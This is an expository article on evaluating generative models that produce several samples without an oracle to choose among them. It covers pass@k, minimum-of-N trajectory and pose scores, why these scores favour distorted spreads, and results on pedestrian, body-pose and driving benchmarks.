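# Scoring generative models on several samples without an oracle that picks the best one

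## Several samples, one outcome and no one to choose

A generative model takes an input and produces one of many possible outputs at random, so two runs on the same input will usually give different outputs. The model may answer a question, produce a three-dimensional shape from a photograph, or predict a pedestrian's path over the next few seconds from the last few seconds of their walk. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. This definition extends to shapes and paths, and a sample is one draw from the distribution.

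The randomness can enter in different ways. A language model writes text piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece, and the software draws one at each step. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, while higher values give unlikely pieces a better chance. Models of movement often work differently. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a pedestrian model in which a neural network receives the observed paths and a vector of random numbers, and a new vector produces a new path.

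Evaluators draw several samples for two largely unrelated reasons. The first is that the input may allow more than one answer. Two people walking towards each other can pass on either side, and nothing in their earlier steps settles which. A single photograph of a chair does not show its back, so many shapes fit it, a problem that Fan, Su and Guibas (2016) set out to handle in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*. Even a perfect model would give varied outputs in these cases. The second reason is that the model may be unreliable even when the answer is settled. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which a single sample from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

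Either way, the evaluator has N outputs (many papers write K or k) for one input and must turn them into a score.

### Three questions behind one number

A score computed on several samples can measure the quality of the single output a user would receive, whether any output in the set is good, or whether the spread of the outputs matches the real uncertainty.

For example, a car might approach a junction where 80% of cars in similar situations turn left and 20% turn right. Three models each produce six sample paths, the number that driving benchmarks typically request, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026).

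| Model's outputs | One sample is right | At least one of six is right | Error in the chance of a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
| Left or right, equally often | 50% | 98.4% | 30 points |
| Left 80%, right 20% | 68% | 94.8% | 0 points |

A different model wins each column. The bottom model has the junction exactly right but wins only the column that measures the spread. The coin-flipping model contains no information beyond the fact that the road forks, yet it is the most likely to include the true turn among its six samples. That result depends on the number of samples. With two, the coin-flipping model scores 75% and comes last, and it overtakes the accurate model at four.

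Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for one of their code models was 0.2 when it had a single try at each problem, but 0.8 when it had 100 tries and needed only one success. With 100 tries, more varied programs make a success more likely, and the wrong ones don't lower the score. If a developer tunes the temperature for the 100-try score and ships the model at that setting, a user who sees only one program is less likely to get a correct one.

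The third question is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it implies match how often the events happen. If a model sends 80% of its samples left at each of a thousand junctions, cars should turn left at about 800 of them. A single junction cannot confirm or refute this, because the car turns only once. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that predicts the citywide average at every junction can be perfectly calibrated but of very little use to a driver.

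### Distances to the one path that happened

For paths, evaluators measure how far a prediction is from the truth instead of marking it right or wrong. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all predicted time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only. When a model outputs several paths, the evaluator can compute the error of each and keep the smallest, which gives minADE and minFDE. If three predicted end points lie 1.5, 4 and 9 metres from the true one, minFDE is 1.5 metres, and it would stay the same if the worst end point were even farther away.

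Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, explain the minimum as a way to compare models that produce one path with models that produce many, but the comparison favours models that produce many. Gupta and colleagues tested one version of their pedestrian model both ways, predicting 4.8 seconds ahead. Its average ADE over five datasets was 0.74 metres with one sample and 0.67 metres with the best of 20. A plain recurrent network with a single prediction scored 0.70, which is better than the new model with one sample but worse than its best of 20.

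The two minima can come from different paths. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026), which tests a driving model on heavy lorries, takes the lowest-error candidate separately for each metric. The model may therefore not have produced any single path that matches both figures.

### Selectors and oracles

Finding which of 20 predicted paths is closest requires knowing where the pedestrian went, and a car on the road doesn't yet have that information. Oracle selection means picking the best output by comparing each with the right answer, which only an evaluator can do. A deployed system needs a selector, which is any procedure that picks one output from several without using the right answer. It might take a majority vote, grade the outputs with a second model, or use the first model's own probabilities.

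A selector can score far below an oracle. Chen and colleagues compared the two on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program and check its results. A fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples and a selector that took the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. With the unit tests as the oracle, it solved 77.5%, so the selector achieved about a sixth of the oracle's gain over a single sample.

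A selector can also do worse than a random pick. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle picks the 0.90 answer, and a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that ranks the three weaker answers perfectly but underrates the best one picks the 0.70 answer. More candidates do not necessarily help either. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions under written rules, points out that an oracle's score can never fall as candidates are added, while a learned scorer may prefer a new wrong answer to the right one it already had.

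In some fields, a real selector comes close to an oracle. The proof checker Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid without having seen a solution beforehand. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) treat it as an oracle that users can have in practice in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They add that not all mathematical proofs can go through Lean, and that human judgement is expensive and noisy. Most questions people ask a language model have no such tool.

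The term "best-of-N" can confuse readers because researchers use it in two senses. In work on language models, it usually means drawing N responses, scoring each with a reward model (a model that estimates how good a response is), and returning the top one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model here as a re-ranker and warns that if it is flawed, a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit its errors. In trajectory prediction, the term can mean keeping the candidate with the lowest error against the recorded path, as it does in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024). Only the first procedure can be used in a product, because the second requires the recorded path. It is safer to keep "best-of-N" for the method with a selector, and to call the other one oracle selection and its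 result a minimum-of-N score. The lorry paper avoids the confusion by labelling its figures "oracle best-of-16" and adding that they assume no online selector with access to the truth.

### Paths, answers and harms

How much the missing oracle matters depends on what the outputs are for.

A forecast of a path or a body pose is a point in a continuous space, so no sample will match the outcome exactly. The evaluator also sees only one of the many outcomes that could have happened. If a lorry driver stayed in lane when overtaking would have been equally sensible, a model that predicts overtaking still gets an error. The lorry paper acknowledges this limitation. The spread of the samples is useful here because a planner has to allow for the futures that did not occur as well as the one that did.

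A program or the answer to a sum is either right or wrong. All the samples are attempts at the same goal, so variety among them is useful only if it raises the chance of producing a correct one that someone can then recognise. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that repeated sampling in general can produce a correct solution without ensuring that it is selected.

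For outputs that should never occur, such as working instructions for a weapon, the worst sample is the one that matters. A model that gives a harmful answer in 1% of draws will look safe on most single tries, but over 100 independent tries the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The person who keeps asking may be able to tell which reply works and select it. A score for the whole set can therefore measure this threat accurately, even though it would overstate the performance of a navigation system.

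### Where oracle scoring came from

Oracle scores originated in speech recognition, where they measured one part of a larger system. *The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) describes a recogniser that lists the most likely sentences for later components to rescore using grammar and meaning. Checking whether the correct sentence is on the list makes sense for such a system, because later components can't choose a sentence that is missing. With a simple statistical grammar, the correct sentence was in the top 24 for 99% of 215 test sentences. Without one, it was missing from the list about a fifth of the time. In one example, the correct command, "Set chart switch resolution to high", came fifth, behind several versions that began "Set charts which".

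The oracle word error rate came from these lists. It is the share of words a system would get wrong if somebody always picked its best transcript. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, report a system whose error rate falls from 5.94% to 1.09% when the oracle has 1,000 alternatives to choose from. They print such figures in italics to mark them as possibly unrealistic. Researchers still use the measure as a ceiling on performance. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) gives oracle error rates of 4.44% with 16 alternatives and 3.53% with 128, and judges its selection methods by how much of the gap to that ceiling they close.

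Image classification adopted a similar approach because labels were expensive. The ImageNet challenge labelled only one object per picture. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, with nothing to indicate which of the two an algorithm should name. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that an algorithm could therefore return five labels and counted as correct if any of them matched. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found that more than a fifth of the images contain objects from several classes. It also found that top-5 scoring inflates accuracy on pictures with only one object, where the extra labels are just extra guesses.

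In computer vision, Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012) then turned the idea into a training objective. Their paper, *Multiple Choice Learning*, proposed an "oracle" or "hindsight" loss that scores a set of outputs only by its most accurate member. They intended the set for a user who would pick from it or a later program that would re-rank it, and wrote that ideally this second stage would itself judge the set. They also noted that the loss allows hedging, because one perfect output brings it to zero whatever else is in the set.

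Fan and colleagues adopted a closest-sample loss for three-dimensional shapes because an ordinary loss pushes a network towards a blurred average of all the shapes that fit the photograph. Gupta and colleagues used a similar loss to predict pedestrians' paths, and also scored their model on the closest of its 20 samples. The evaluator therefore used the true path to choose among the samples, where the speech recogniser had used grammar and meaning. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, traced the use of the loss and its variants in depth maps, activity prediction and other fields, and warned that as a score it favours models with less sharp distributions.

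In 2019, Kulal and colleagues scored code generation by counting a programming problem as solved if any of k samples passed the tests. Chen and colleagues made that measure, pass@k, the standard for HumanEval. They justified it by saying that programmers also work through several attempts and bug fixes, but acknowledged that it assumes an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best sample. They noted that an autocomplete tool has no unit tests and should show the user one completion.

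Driving benchmarks have since required models to give each of their six predicted paths a confidence score for how likely it is. But in July 2026, Knoche and colleagues found that the metrics of Argoverse 2 and Waymo, which they call the two most popular benchmarks, still do not directly evaluate a model's predictive distribution.

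## Why the minimum over N samples rewards the wrong spread

For N samples x1, …, xN and an outcome y, the minimum-of-N score is

min( |x1 − y|, …, |xN − y| )

Here |x − y| is the distance between a sample and the outcome, measured as ADE for minADE and FDE for minFDE. Researchers who estimate body poses use minMPJPE. MPJPE, the mean per joint position error, is the distance averaged over the body's joints.

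A single score depends on chance, so we compare models by their expected score, where lower is better. This is the average over the random samples and over all the outcomes that could have followed the same input. Ideally, no model would have a lower expected score than one whose samples follow the true distribution of outcomes. Forecasters call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution.

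Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024) proved in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score* that the minimum is improper and that the average error over all samples is too, so going back to the average would not solve the problem.

### The average error favours a single point

Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A perfect model draws its samples from the same distribution, and the expected distance between a sample and the outcome is 1.13σ. If a model always outputs the centre of the distribution, the expected distance is 0.80σ. This second model represents none of the uncertainty, yet its average error is 29% lower. Shahroudi and colleagues use this example as their proof.

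In *Multi-Hypothesis 3D Human Pose Estimation Metrics Favor Miscalibrated Distributions*, Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues (2022) show the same for squared errors. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcomes, which the model can't change, plus the average squared distance between the model's samples and the true mean, which is zero if every sample equals that mean.

Taking the minimum removes the penalty for samples far from the outcome, but the spread that scores best is still not the true one. It can be too wide or too narrow, depending on the number of samples and the number of dimensions of the outcome.

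### A yes-or-no outcome

At the junction where 80% of cars turn left, let p be the true probability of a left turn and q the share of the model's samples that go left. The error is 0 if at least one of K samples has the right turn and 1 if none does. The car turns left with probability p, and then all K samples are wrong with probability (1 − q)^K. It turns right with probability 1 − p, and then all are wrong with probability q^K. The expected score is therefore

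p(1 − q)^K + (1 − p)q^K

For K of 2 or more, this curve has a single lowest point, where its slope with respect to q is zero. That happens when p(1 − q)^(K−1) equals (1 − p)q^(K−1), which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K−1))

The best odds for the model to use are the (K−1)th root of the true odds. With p = 0.8, the true odds are 4 to 1.

| Samples K | Best share of left turns q | Expected score at q = 0.8 (the truth) | Expected score at the best q |
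|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.23% | 0.00008% |

With one sample, the expected score is linear in q, so the model scores best by always predicting the more common turn. With two samples, the best q is the true probability, because the expected score equals the expected squared error of a predicted probability, which is a proper scoring rule. With three or more samples, the best q lies between the true probability and one half, and it approaches one half as K grows. Shahroudi and colleagues report the same pattern and add that the score is strictly proper in this case only with two samples.

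The score favours a split closer to even than the true one because repeated samples of the same turn are redundant. Among 20 samples from an accurate model, about 16 go left, though one would be enough. Changing some of those to right turns barely worsens the score when the car goes left, and it helps when the car goes right. The effect is strong even when the outcome is nearly certain. If 99% of cars turned left, a model with six samples would get its best expected score by giving left turns a probability of only 71%.

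### The square root

Paths vary continuously, so the closest sample is never exactly right, and every extra sample nearby lowers the score a little. Thiede and Brahma proved that for large N, the probability density (probability per unit of length, area or volume) with the lowest expected score is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled so that it totals 1.

The argument divides a line into narrow bins. If the model gives a bin probability P, about NP samples land there, and the distance from an outcome in that bin to the nearest sample is proportional to 1/(NP). If the bin's true probability is T, the expected score is proportional to the sum of T/P over all bins. When this sum is at its minimum, moving a little probability between bins doesn't change it. This requires T/P² to be the same in every bin, so P must be proportional to the square root of T.

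Suppose 90% of outcomes fall evenly in the left half of a line and 10% fall evenly in the right half. The true density is nine times as high on the left. The square root reduces this ratio to three, so the best-scoring model puts 75% of its samples on the left and 25% on the right. The sum of T/P is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 for this model and 2 for the accurate one, so the distorted model's expected error is 20% lower.

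Thiede and Brahma checked the theorem by simulation. They drew 50,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared each with 256 samples from the same density raised to a power k. The resulting density is also normal, with standard deviation 1/√k, so a lower k means a wider spread. They ran this comparison 100 times for each of a range of k values. The true distribution has k = 1, but the lowest average score came at k = 0.5, where the samples are 1.41 times as spread out as the outcomes.

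That simulation compared ready-made distributions without training a model. In a second one, they trained a small neural network on the minimum over 128 samples, with outcomes drawn from pairs of overlapping normal distributions. The network learned a distribution that was visibly too wide. Squaring its density, which should undo a square root, reduced its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution from 0.128 to 0.019, where zero means the two distributions are identical. So the theorem also predicts what a trained model learns, at least in this small case. Training often got stuck in poor solutions unless they started with a low N and raised it gradually.

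### The exponent depends on the number of dimensions

Thiede and Brahma state their theorem for outcomes with any number of dimensions, but they prove it only for one. Their proof relies on the nearest distance being proportional to 1/(NP), which is not true in higher dimensions. Halving the distance to the nearest sample takes twice as many samples on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions.

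The general result follows from the same kind of argument. Let f be the true density and g the model's density. A ball of radius r around an outcome y has volume ωr^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For large N and small r, it contains about N·g(y)·ω·r^d samples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about exp(−N·g(y)·ω·r^d). This gives an expected distance to the nearest sample of

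Γ(1 + 1/d) · (ω·N·g(y))^(−1/d)

where Γ(1 + 1/d), a value of the gamma function, is a constant between 0.88 and 1. Averaging over the outcomes leaves an expected score proportional to

N^(−1/d) · ∫ f(y) · g(y)^(−1/d) dy

For g to minimise the integral while still integrating to 1, f(y)·g(y)^(−(d+1)/d) must be the same at every point. The best density g is therefore proportional to f^(d/(d+1)). When d = 1, g is proportional to the square root of f. As d grows, the exponent approaches 1, the value at which g equals the true density f.

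| Dimensions d | Exponent d/(d+1) | Best share in a half that has 90% of outcomes | Best spread for a normal distribution (truth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 81% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 88% | 1.05 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 90% | 1.01 |

Mathematicians studying quantization knew this result long before anyone scored pedestrian paths. Quantization replaces a signal by the nearest entry in a fixed list of n codes. The expected distance from the signal to its nearest code, called the distortion, is the same quantity as the expected minimum-of-N score. Cohort (2004), in *Limit Theorems for Random Normalized Distortion*, analyses codes that are independent random draws, as a generative model's samples are. He gives the limit derived above and states that the best density for the codes is f^(d/(d+r)), where r is the power to which the score raises the distance. For plain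 distance, r is 1 and the exponent is d/(d+1). In one dimension this is a half, and squared distance would make it a third. Yukich (2008), in *Limit Theorems for Multi-Dimensional Random Quantizers*, states the same limit and takes it from a book by Graf and Luschgy.

Cohort credits the optimal density to Paul Zador, who also studied codes whose points are placed optimally instead of drawn at random. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) traces work on optimal placement from Zador's doctoral thesis in the 1960s, through an extension by Bucklew and Wise whose proof had a gap, to the first rigorous proof by Graf and Luschgy in 2000. Optimally placed points have the same density, f^(d/(d+r)), so the distortion also affects models that output a planned set of different paths instead of independent draws. The theorem holds for any distance measure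 that is a norm, including the averages over time steps or joints in minADE and minMPJPE.

These results correct the theorem as Thiede and Brahma printed it. For the plain distance they used, the square root is right only in one dimension. The last line of their proof limits the result to cases where the nearest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, which happens only in one dimension, but the theorem omits this condition. In their ten-dimensional simulation, the best exponent was close to 0.5 even for small N, which they called surprising. It doesn't fit the theory, which gives 0.91 for very large N and, as the next simulation suggests, a distribution narrower than the truth for small N. Shahroudi and colleagues later repeated the square root without limiting it to one dimension, although they noted that the minimum can favour a distribution that is too wide or too sharp, depending on K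 and the number of dimensions.

The correction matters for the driving metrics. An end point on a map has two dimensions, so the exponent for minFDE is 0.67 and the forecast that scores best is noticeably too wide. A path of 12 positions has 24 dimensions, so the exponent for minADE is 0.96, which would make minADE almost harmless if N were very large. In 24 dimensions, no evaluation uses nearly enough samples for the theory to apply.

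### Few samples in many dimensions

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues simulated what happens with realistic numbers of samples, using outcomes that followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. They gave the model the correct centre and searched for the standard deviation with the lowest minMPJPE, for many combinations of dimensions and samples. The best standard deviation increased with the number of samples and decreased with the number of dimensions. With 45 dimensions and 200 samples, their equivalent of a typical body-pose evaluation, it was below 0.5. This overconfident distribution had a better minMPJPE than the true distribution but a worse log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model considers the outcomes that occur.

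They explain this in terms of risk. If a model has few samples to cover a large space, a sample far from the centre will probably also be far from the outcome, so staying near the centre is safer.

*Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) gives formulas for the size of this effect. In one example, outcomes are distributed uniformly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a model draws n samples uniformly from the surface of a sphere with the same centre. In three dimensions, the expected squared distance to the nearest sample is lowest when the model's sphere has radius (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.71 for six samples and 0.90 for 20.

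In 45 dimensions with 200 samples, the formula gives a best radius of about 0.40. The expected squared errors are as follows:

| What the 200 samples do | Expected squared distance to the nearest |
|---|---|
| Follow the true distribution (radius 1) | 1.20 |
| All sit at the centre | 1.00 |
| Lie on the best sphere (radius 0.40) | 0.84 |

Suppose outcomes are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 45 dimensions. A model that repeats the centre 200 times beats a model that has the distribution exactly right. Two random points on the sphere nearly always lie at close to right angles as seen from the centre, which puts them about 1.41 apart. Even the nearest of 200 samples is usually about 1.1 away from the outcome, while the centre is exactly 1 away from every possible outcome. The accurate model would need nearly 3,000 samples to beat the repeated centre. A normal distribution in many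 dimensions behaves similarly, because nearly all of its samples lie at a similar distance from the centre.

Drawing more samples is not a practical remedy. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that if the number of samples grows as λ^d, with λ > 1, the best radius approaches √(1 − 1/λ²) times the true radius. If the number grows more slowly than any such power, the best radius shrinks to zero. By this formula, bringing the best radius to 90% of the true radius in 45 dimensions would take more than 10^16 samples. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky describe the sample sizes needed to see Zador's result in high dimensions as astronomically large.

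Both distortions can occur in one forecast. At the junction, the car can turn only left or right, but its exact path within each turn has many dimensions. If the two turns lie far apart, missing the correct turn adds much more error than any deviation within it. With six samples, the best-scoring model will then send roughly 57% of them left instead of 80%, and will draw the paths within each turn close to that turn's average. Its forecast is therefore underconfident about the direction and overconfident about the path. A single correction, such as squaring the density, cannot fix both.

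The minimum is still useful. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found in simulations that minimising it leads to the correct mean but the wrong spread. Thiede and Brahma keep it as one of two metrics because it scores a path as a whole, and they add the log-likelihood at each time step to check the spread. If two models have the same spread and use the same number of samples, the minimum can show which is better centred. But a developer who tunes a model to this score can change the spread as well.

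### More samples lower every model's score

A larger N also makes the score less informative. Suppose a sample has some chance c, however small, of landing within a centimetre of the outcome. The chance that none of N samples does so is (1 − c)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The same holds for any other distance, so the expected minimum error tends to zero for every model whose samples can fall close to every possible outcome. Shahroudi and colleagues prove this for the minimum and for the average of the L lowest errors, as long as L stays fixed while N grows.

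The condition is easy to satisfy. A normal distribution of any width meets it, and so does a model that ignores its input and scatters end points over the whole city. Such a model will reach a given error with enough samples, though it needs far more than a good model does.

Two models can score differently at the same N because the integral of f·g^(−1/d) depends on the model. That integral is lowest at the distorted density, so even a comparison at equal N favours the wrong spread. The error falls more slowly with N in higher dimensions. On a line, doubling a large number of samples roughly halves the error. In the 24 dimensions of a 12-step path, by the large-N formula, halving it takes about 17 million times as many samples.

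Comparing scores at different N can reverse a ranking. In *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi and Kull generated artificial paths in which only one coordinate varied, and compared a model with the correct distribution with one whose spread was too small. At the last step, the correct model had a minimum error of 0.020 with 50 samples, 0.011 with 100 and 0.004 with 300. The narrow model had 0.029, 0.018 and 0.008. The narrow model was worse at each sample size, but its error with 300 samples was lower than the correct model's with 100. The energy score, the proper score they proposed as a replacement, changed by less than 3% for either model over the same range.

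## What oracle scores did to motion and pose benchmarks

The proofs and simulations so far relied on a known distribution of outcomes. Recordings of real people and cars show only one outcome per scene, so the correct spread of predictions is unknown. Researchers have worked around this by scoring the same models twice, once by the lowest error among the samples and once by a measure that uses all the samples.

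### Pedestrians

ETH/UCY, a set of five recordings of people walking, is one of the best-known tests of pedestrian prediction. Shahroudi and Kull point out that its leaderboard ranked models by minADE and minFDE. Shahroudi and colleagues took three models, SGCN, STGCNN and PECNet, that another team had already trained on these recordings, and sampled from each in three ways. Plain random sampling feeds the model independent random numbers. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling spaces the numbers more evenly than random draws. A non-probability sampling network (NPSN) is an extra neural network that learns where to place the samples.

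Each cell below gives the minADE in metres and then the energy score, averaged over the five recordings. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Random | Quasi-Monte Carlo | NPSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |
| STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |

Switching SGCN from quasi-Monte Carlo to NPSN cut its minADE by 28% and left its energy score unchanged. For STGCNN, the same switch cut minADE by 26% but made the energy score 5% worse. On three of the five recordings, STGCNN's energy score was worse with NPSN than with plain random sampling. PECNet improved on both measures, so placing samples deliberately doesn't always make the distribution worse.

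The choice of score changes the ranking a lot. STGCNN with NPSN ties for second place among the nine combinations on minADE but comes eighth on the energy score. SGCN with plain random sampling rises from seventh on minADE to third on the energy score.

This comparison is a little unfair to NPSN. The energy score treats the paths in a set as equally likely futures, but NPSN is designed to space its paths out, so they may not be meant that way. The results show that the gains in minADE were mostly not gains in forecasting how likely each future is, but they don't establish that the NPSN paths are a worse list of possibilities.

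In *Social-Implicit*, Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues tested the minimum more directly by shifting every path predicted by several models, first by 1 cm and then by 10 cm. The best-of-20 errors stayed the same or barely changed, presumably because another sample was about as close after the shift. Yet leading models on ETH/UCY often differ by only 1 cm in ADE, and the researchers say that gap could come from an annotation error or a lucky sample.

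They propose two other metrics. The average Mahalanobis distance (AMD) fits a smooth distribution to the samples and measures how many standard deviations the true position is from the distribution's centre. A model could lower its AMD just by predicting a very large spread, so they pair it with the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), the variance of the predictions in their widest direction.

On ETH/UCY, a model called ExpertTraj has a best-of-20 ADE of 0.17 metres, slightly better than the 0.19 metres of another model, Trajectron++. But ExpertTraj's AMD is 38.4, compared with 1.84 for Trajectron++, and it had usable AMD results on only three of the five recordings. Its AMV of 0.004 square metres corresponds to a spread of about 6 cm. A few cases with almost no spread probably dominate its AMD, because 38 standard deviations of 6 cm would put the true position more than two metres away. Even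 so, the figures suggest that ExpertTraj is badly overconfident, which its best-of-20 ADE does not show.

Mohamed and colleagues also average the AMD and AMV into one indicator of a good model, which is harder to defend because it adds standard deviations to square metres. The two metrics are more useful separately, because which model has the lowest average depends on the unit of length. Suppose that true positions scatter around a correctly predicted centre with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The average is then lowest for a model with a standard deviation of about 40 cm if the evaluator works in metres, but 1.8 cm if the evaluator works in centimetres.

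### Body poses

The cleanest experiment comes from Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, who changed only the spread of a model's samples. They used Human3.6M, a large dataset of actors performing everyday activities, with the true positions of their joints recorded by motion capture. They took an established network that predicts a single three-dimensional pose from the joint positions in a picture, left it unchanged, and produced 200 poses per picture by adding normally distributed noise to its output. They tuned the noise through 15 numbers, shared across all pictures, either for the lowest minMPJPE or for the highest likelihood.

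The calibration test used the distance from the true joint to the middle of the 200 predictions. If a model is calibrated, the true joint falls within the innermost half of its predictions half of the time, within the innermost 90% nine times out of ten, and so on. The calibration error is the average gap between these expected frequencies and the observed ones, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 0.5.

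| Model | minMPJPE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, one pose | 62.9 mm | – |
| Noise tuned for minMPJPE | 54.8 mm | 0.42 |
| Noise tuned for likelihood | 60.1 mm | 0.07 |
| Published model from 2019 | 46.7 mm | 0.36 |
| Published model from 2021 | 44.3 mm | 0.18 |

The noise doesn't depend on the image, so it can't reflect which limbs are hidden or which poses are ambiguous. It still lowered the error by 8 mm, or 13%, when the evaluator picked the best of 200 poses. A developer who chose between the two noise settings by minMPJPE would pick the one with six times the calibration error.

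The two measures don't always conflict, though. The 2021 model beats the 2019 one on both. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also trained a new model to maximize likelihood, which reached a minimum error of 57.5 mm with a calibration error of 0.08. Adding a term that pulls its central prediction towards the true pose improved the minimum to 53.0 mm without worsening calibration. A version with about ten times as many parameters reached 48.5 mm, but its calibration error rose to 0.23.

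On hidden joints, where the uncertainty matters most, the model trained only for likelihood had a lower minimum error than the 2021 model (47.0 mm against 51.1 mm) and a lower calibration error (0.07 against 0.26). Because the minimum error can be used to identify the right centre but not the right spread, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues suggest using minMPJPE only to choose among models that are already well calibrated.

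### Cars

Entrants to Argoverse 2 and Waymo submit six paths per car, but the two benchmarks reward different sets of six. The main metric of Argoverse 2 is a variant of minFDE. Waymo's main metric, soft mAP, uses a rectangle around the true end point, sized according to the car's speed. The most confident prediction inside the rectangle counts as a hit, any others inside it are ignored, and those outside count as false alarms. Both benchmarks also report a miss rate, the share of cars for which no prediction lands close enough.

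Knoche and colleagues explain that distance metrics favour several similar paths around the most likely future, while window metrics favour paths that are far apart. For example, a second path half a metre from the first may lower minFDE, a distance metric, but it can't add another hit under a window metric.

Developers have adapted their models to one or the other. Those who aim at minFDE often train only the path closest to the truth, a method called winner-takes-all. Those who aim at soft mAP often generate 64 candidates and delete any that lie near a more confident one. Some even make the deletion radius grow with the length of the predicted path, which imitates Waymo's speed-dependent rectangle. One model, IMPACT, appears on the Waymo test in two versions. One has a soft mAP of 0.443 and a minFDE of 1.05 metres, and the other has 0.472 and 1.15 metres. (Higher is better for soft mAP.)

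Knoche and colleagues propose training a model only to predict the distribution well, then choosing six paths in a separate step for each metric. That step begins by drawing many end points from the model's distribution and treating each as possibly the true one.

- For minFDE, it places six points and moves them by gradient descent until the average distance from a sampled end point to the nearest of the six stops falling.
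- For soft mAP and the miss rate, it draws a window around every sampled end point and picks the sample that lies in the most windows. The share of windows covered becomes that prediction's confidence. It then ignores those windows and repeats the search until it has six predictions.

Suppose that 80 of 100 sampled end points cluster after a left turn and 20 cluster after a right turn, and that each cluster fits in one window. Of its six points, the window procedure places one on the left with confidence 0.8 and one on the right with confidence 0.2, and the other four add nothing. The distance procedure places about four points on the left and two on the right, because extra points within a cluster still shorten the distances.

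This step also partly fixes minFDE. If a model's distribution is the true one and the procedure finds the best six points for it, no other six points can have a lower expected minFDE. A distorted model can then at most tie with an accurate one, so minFDE becomes a proper score of the distribution. It isn't strictly proper, because different distributions can share the same best six points. The window procedure doesn't guarantee a proper score, because it chooses points one at a time without checking that the final six are the best possible.

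Knoche and colleagues tested the idea on Waymo, where models predict eight seconds ahead. They trained the DONUT network in three ways and scored each version before and after the new step.

| Training objective | minFDE before | minFDE after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.052 m | 1.082 m | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Likelihood of whole paths | 1.087 m | 1.037 m | 12.9% | 9.5% |
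| Likelihood at each time step | 1.224 m | 1.020 m | 14.4% | 9.0% |

The third version has the worst minFDE and miss rate on the network's direct outputs, so a developer going by those scores would discard it. After the new step fits the paths to the metric, it is the best on both. The same step worsened the winner-takes-all version's minFDE, which suggests that its six paths were well tuned to the metric but its distribution was inaccurate.

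An improved form of the third version then set records on the Waymo test for both kinds of metric, among methods that use no extra data or laser scans. With paths chosen for windows, it reached a soft mAP of 0.502 and a minFDE of 1.33 metres. With paths chosen for distance, the same network reached a minFDE of 1.03 metres, but its soft mAP fell to 0.165. The forecast was the same both times, so two thirds of a benchmark score can depend on which six paths a team submits.

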